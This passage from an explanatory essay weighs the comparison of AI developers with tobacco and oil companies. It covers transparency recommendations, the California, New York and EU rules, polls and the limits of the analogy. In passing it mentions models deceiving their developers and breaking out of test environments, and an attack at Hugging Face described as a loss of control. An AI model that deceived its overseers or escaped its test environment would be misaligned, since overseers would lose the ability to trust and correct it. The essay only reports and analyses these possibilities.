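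They therefore recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and testing. They also wanted a system for reporting accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems. They took no position on any particular bill. They said they did not mean to suggest that AI developers have the same motives as cigarette or oil companies, since many developers have asked for transparency and published safety plans. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies' conduct would match these declarations.

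Bommasani and colleagues call the oil companies' internal evidence "conclusive", but Exxon's projections in the early 1980s were forecasts that nobody could yet confirm. They also write that Exxon modelled future warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the shares of its projections that proved consistent with later temperatures, not a measure of how close each one came. The first mistake matters more because it makes the history about a company that hid proof. The question in 1982 was whether to act on a well-founded forecast, which is closer to the choice that governments face over AI.

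Bommasani and colleagues defend acting on forecasts by pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. But physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from established theory, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a more capable system will do. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the science of testing AI as immature. Their case for transparency does not depend on the example, since reporting rules make sense even if the danger turns out to be small.

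They also warned that without clear rules, courts fill the gap slowly and case by case. Their example was a student whose program disabled thousands of computers in 1988. A court convicted him, but the security flaws remained. The lawsuits of 2026 fit that pattern.

### What became law, and who enforces it

California passed a law based largely on these recommendations in September 2025. New York followed in December. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the part that governs the most capable models began to apply in August 2025.

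| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Safety plans | Large developers must publish them | Large developers must publish them | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks |
| Outside evaluation | Not required, but developers must say whether they used it | Not required | A voluntary code calls for it in most cases |
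| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for staff who work on safety | No new protection | General EU whistleblower rules apply |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission's AI Office |
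| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Laws have gone much further in requiring transparency than in requiring outside evaluation, even though outsiders would need to check developers' claims about their own tests. When the California report appeared, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require yearly audits, but New York dropped the audits from its final law.

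California's whistleblower rule fills part of the gap in older laws. An employee who assesses safety risks may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which is where Merrell Williams's papers went. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it injures or kills someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Bonta sued under older laws on nuisance and unfair competition.

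The American fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. In Europe the same company could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

The state laws might not last. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state rules. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could, as it did in 1965 when it replaced stronger state warnings about cigarettes with a mild federal one. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. A federal law therefore looks more likely to add duties than it did a year ago, though Trump could still veto it.

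In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which tried to require strong cigarette warnings in 1964, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand internal documents and act against companies that deceive consumers. But it normally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings a case.

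### What the public believes

Many Americans dislike or distrust AI, but that is not the same as believing it could cause a catastrophe. The answers depend on which of these a pollster asks about:

| Poll of Americans | Question or statement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | The increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 50% |
| YouGov, 2025 | They are concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | About 40% |
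| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | AI companies should do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe | Nearly 75% |

The 2026 figures come from a *New York Times* article summarised in *«Ажиотаж вокруг ИИ напоминает финансовый пузырь»*, a review of the foreign press in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The review paraphrases the poll question. The same poll found that the share of people who think AI is bad for society had risen slightly within a month.

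The largest number in the table is the weakest evidence of whether people expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could still want companies to try harder to prevent it. Few people would ask companies to do less. Someone can also be "concerned" about human extinction while thinking it very unlikely. None of these questions asks for a probability, or whether the danger is more serious than losing a job to AI, which many people find easier to imagine.

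Gallup could track how the public dispute over smoking closed because the question had a correct answer, which scientists knew by the 1960s. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, so polls can't show what share of the public is right about it. A large majority in favour of stricter rules would still matter politically if it lasted, but a shift in opinion during a few months of alarming news is poor evidence that it will.

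### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI developers most resemble tobacco and oil companies in holding the evidence about the risks of their own products. A developer's control over what it publishes can distort what the public learns even when its executives are honest. A developer may sincerely fear that AI will cause human extinction and still play down a fault in the model it plans to release next month.

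The comparison with smoking and climate change is weakest on the evidence. No finding about catastrophic AI risk is as well supported as the link between smoking and lung cancer was by 1965, and the experts who disagree include people with no financial stake in the answer. Because the question is already so uncertain, a company cannot manufacture doubt about it as the tobacco industry did about smoking, though it could do so about narrower questions that researchers have answered, such as whether current models sometimes break out of test environments.

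Experience so far cannot settle the larger question either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through n years without one would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe had been 50% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the world would still have had about a 6% chance of surviving the roughly four years since. Its survival therefore rules out only extremely high yearly risks. It is not evidence that the risk is high, since a risk of zero would explain it even better. The risk is also unlikely to stay the same as AI systems become more capable, so the record is an even weaker guide to future risk. Smoking killed people steadily, which let researchers measure the danger more precisely every year. A single sudden AI disaster would not be preceded by a similar series of smaller harms, although accidents like the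 one at Hugging Face may give some idea of how control fails.

AI develops so quickly that the old ways of ending such disputes are less useful. Minnesota waited more than three and a half years for the last of the cigarette companies' privileged documents. An AI developer may replace its best model several times over that long, so its documents could describe systems that nobody uses any more. They would still be useful for judging the company's honesty.

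Climate change is the closer parallel to AI risk, because scientists had to warn governments before the harm was visible. But climate scientists had a physical theory that predicted a range of warming, while the estimates of forecasters who study AI risk differed by a factor of two hundred in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate.

The choice of examples also biases the argument. People remember tobacco and oil because the warnings proved right. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, fearing that the experiments might create new diseases. They agreed on strict precautions the following year, then relaxed them as research showed the danger to be much smaller than they had feared. The halt delayed their work somewhat but gave them a chance to find out how serious the danger was. Stopping was easier for a small group of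 scientists who mostly depended on public grants than it would be for rival companies. The *New York Times* article that Kommersant summarises makes a similar point about the atomic scientists of 1946. They had one government to persuade, whereas an AI developer that stops alone may fall behind.
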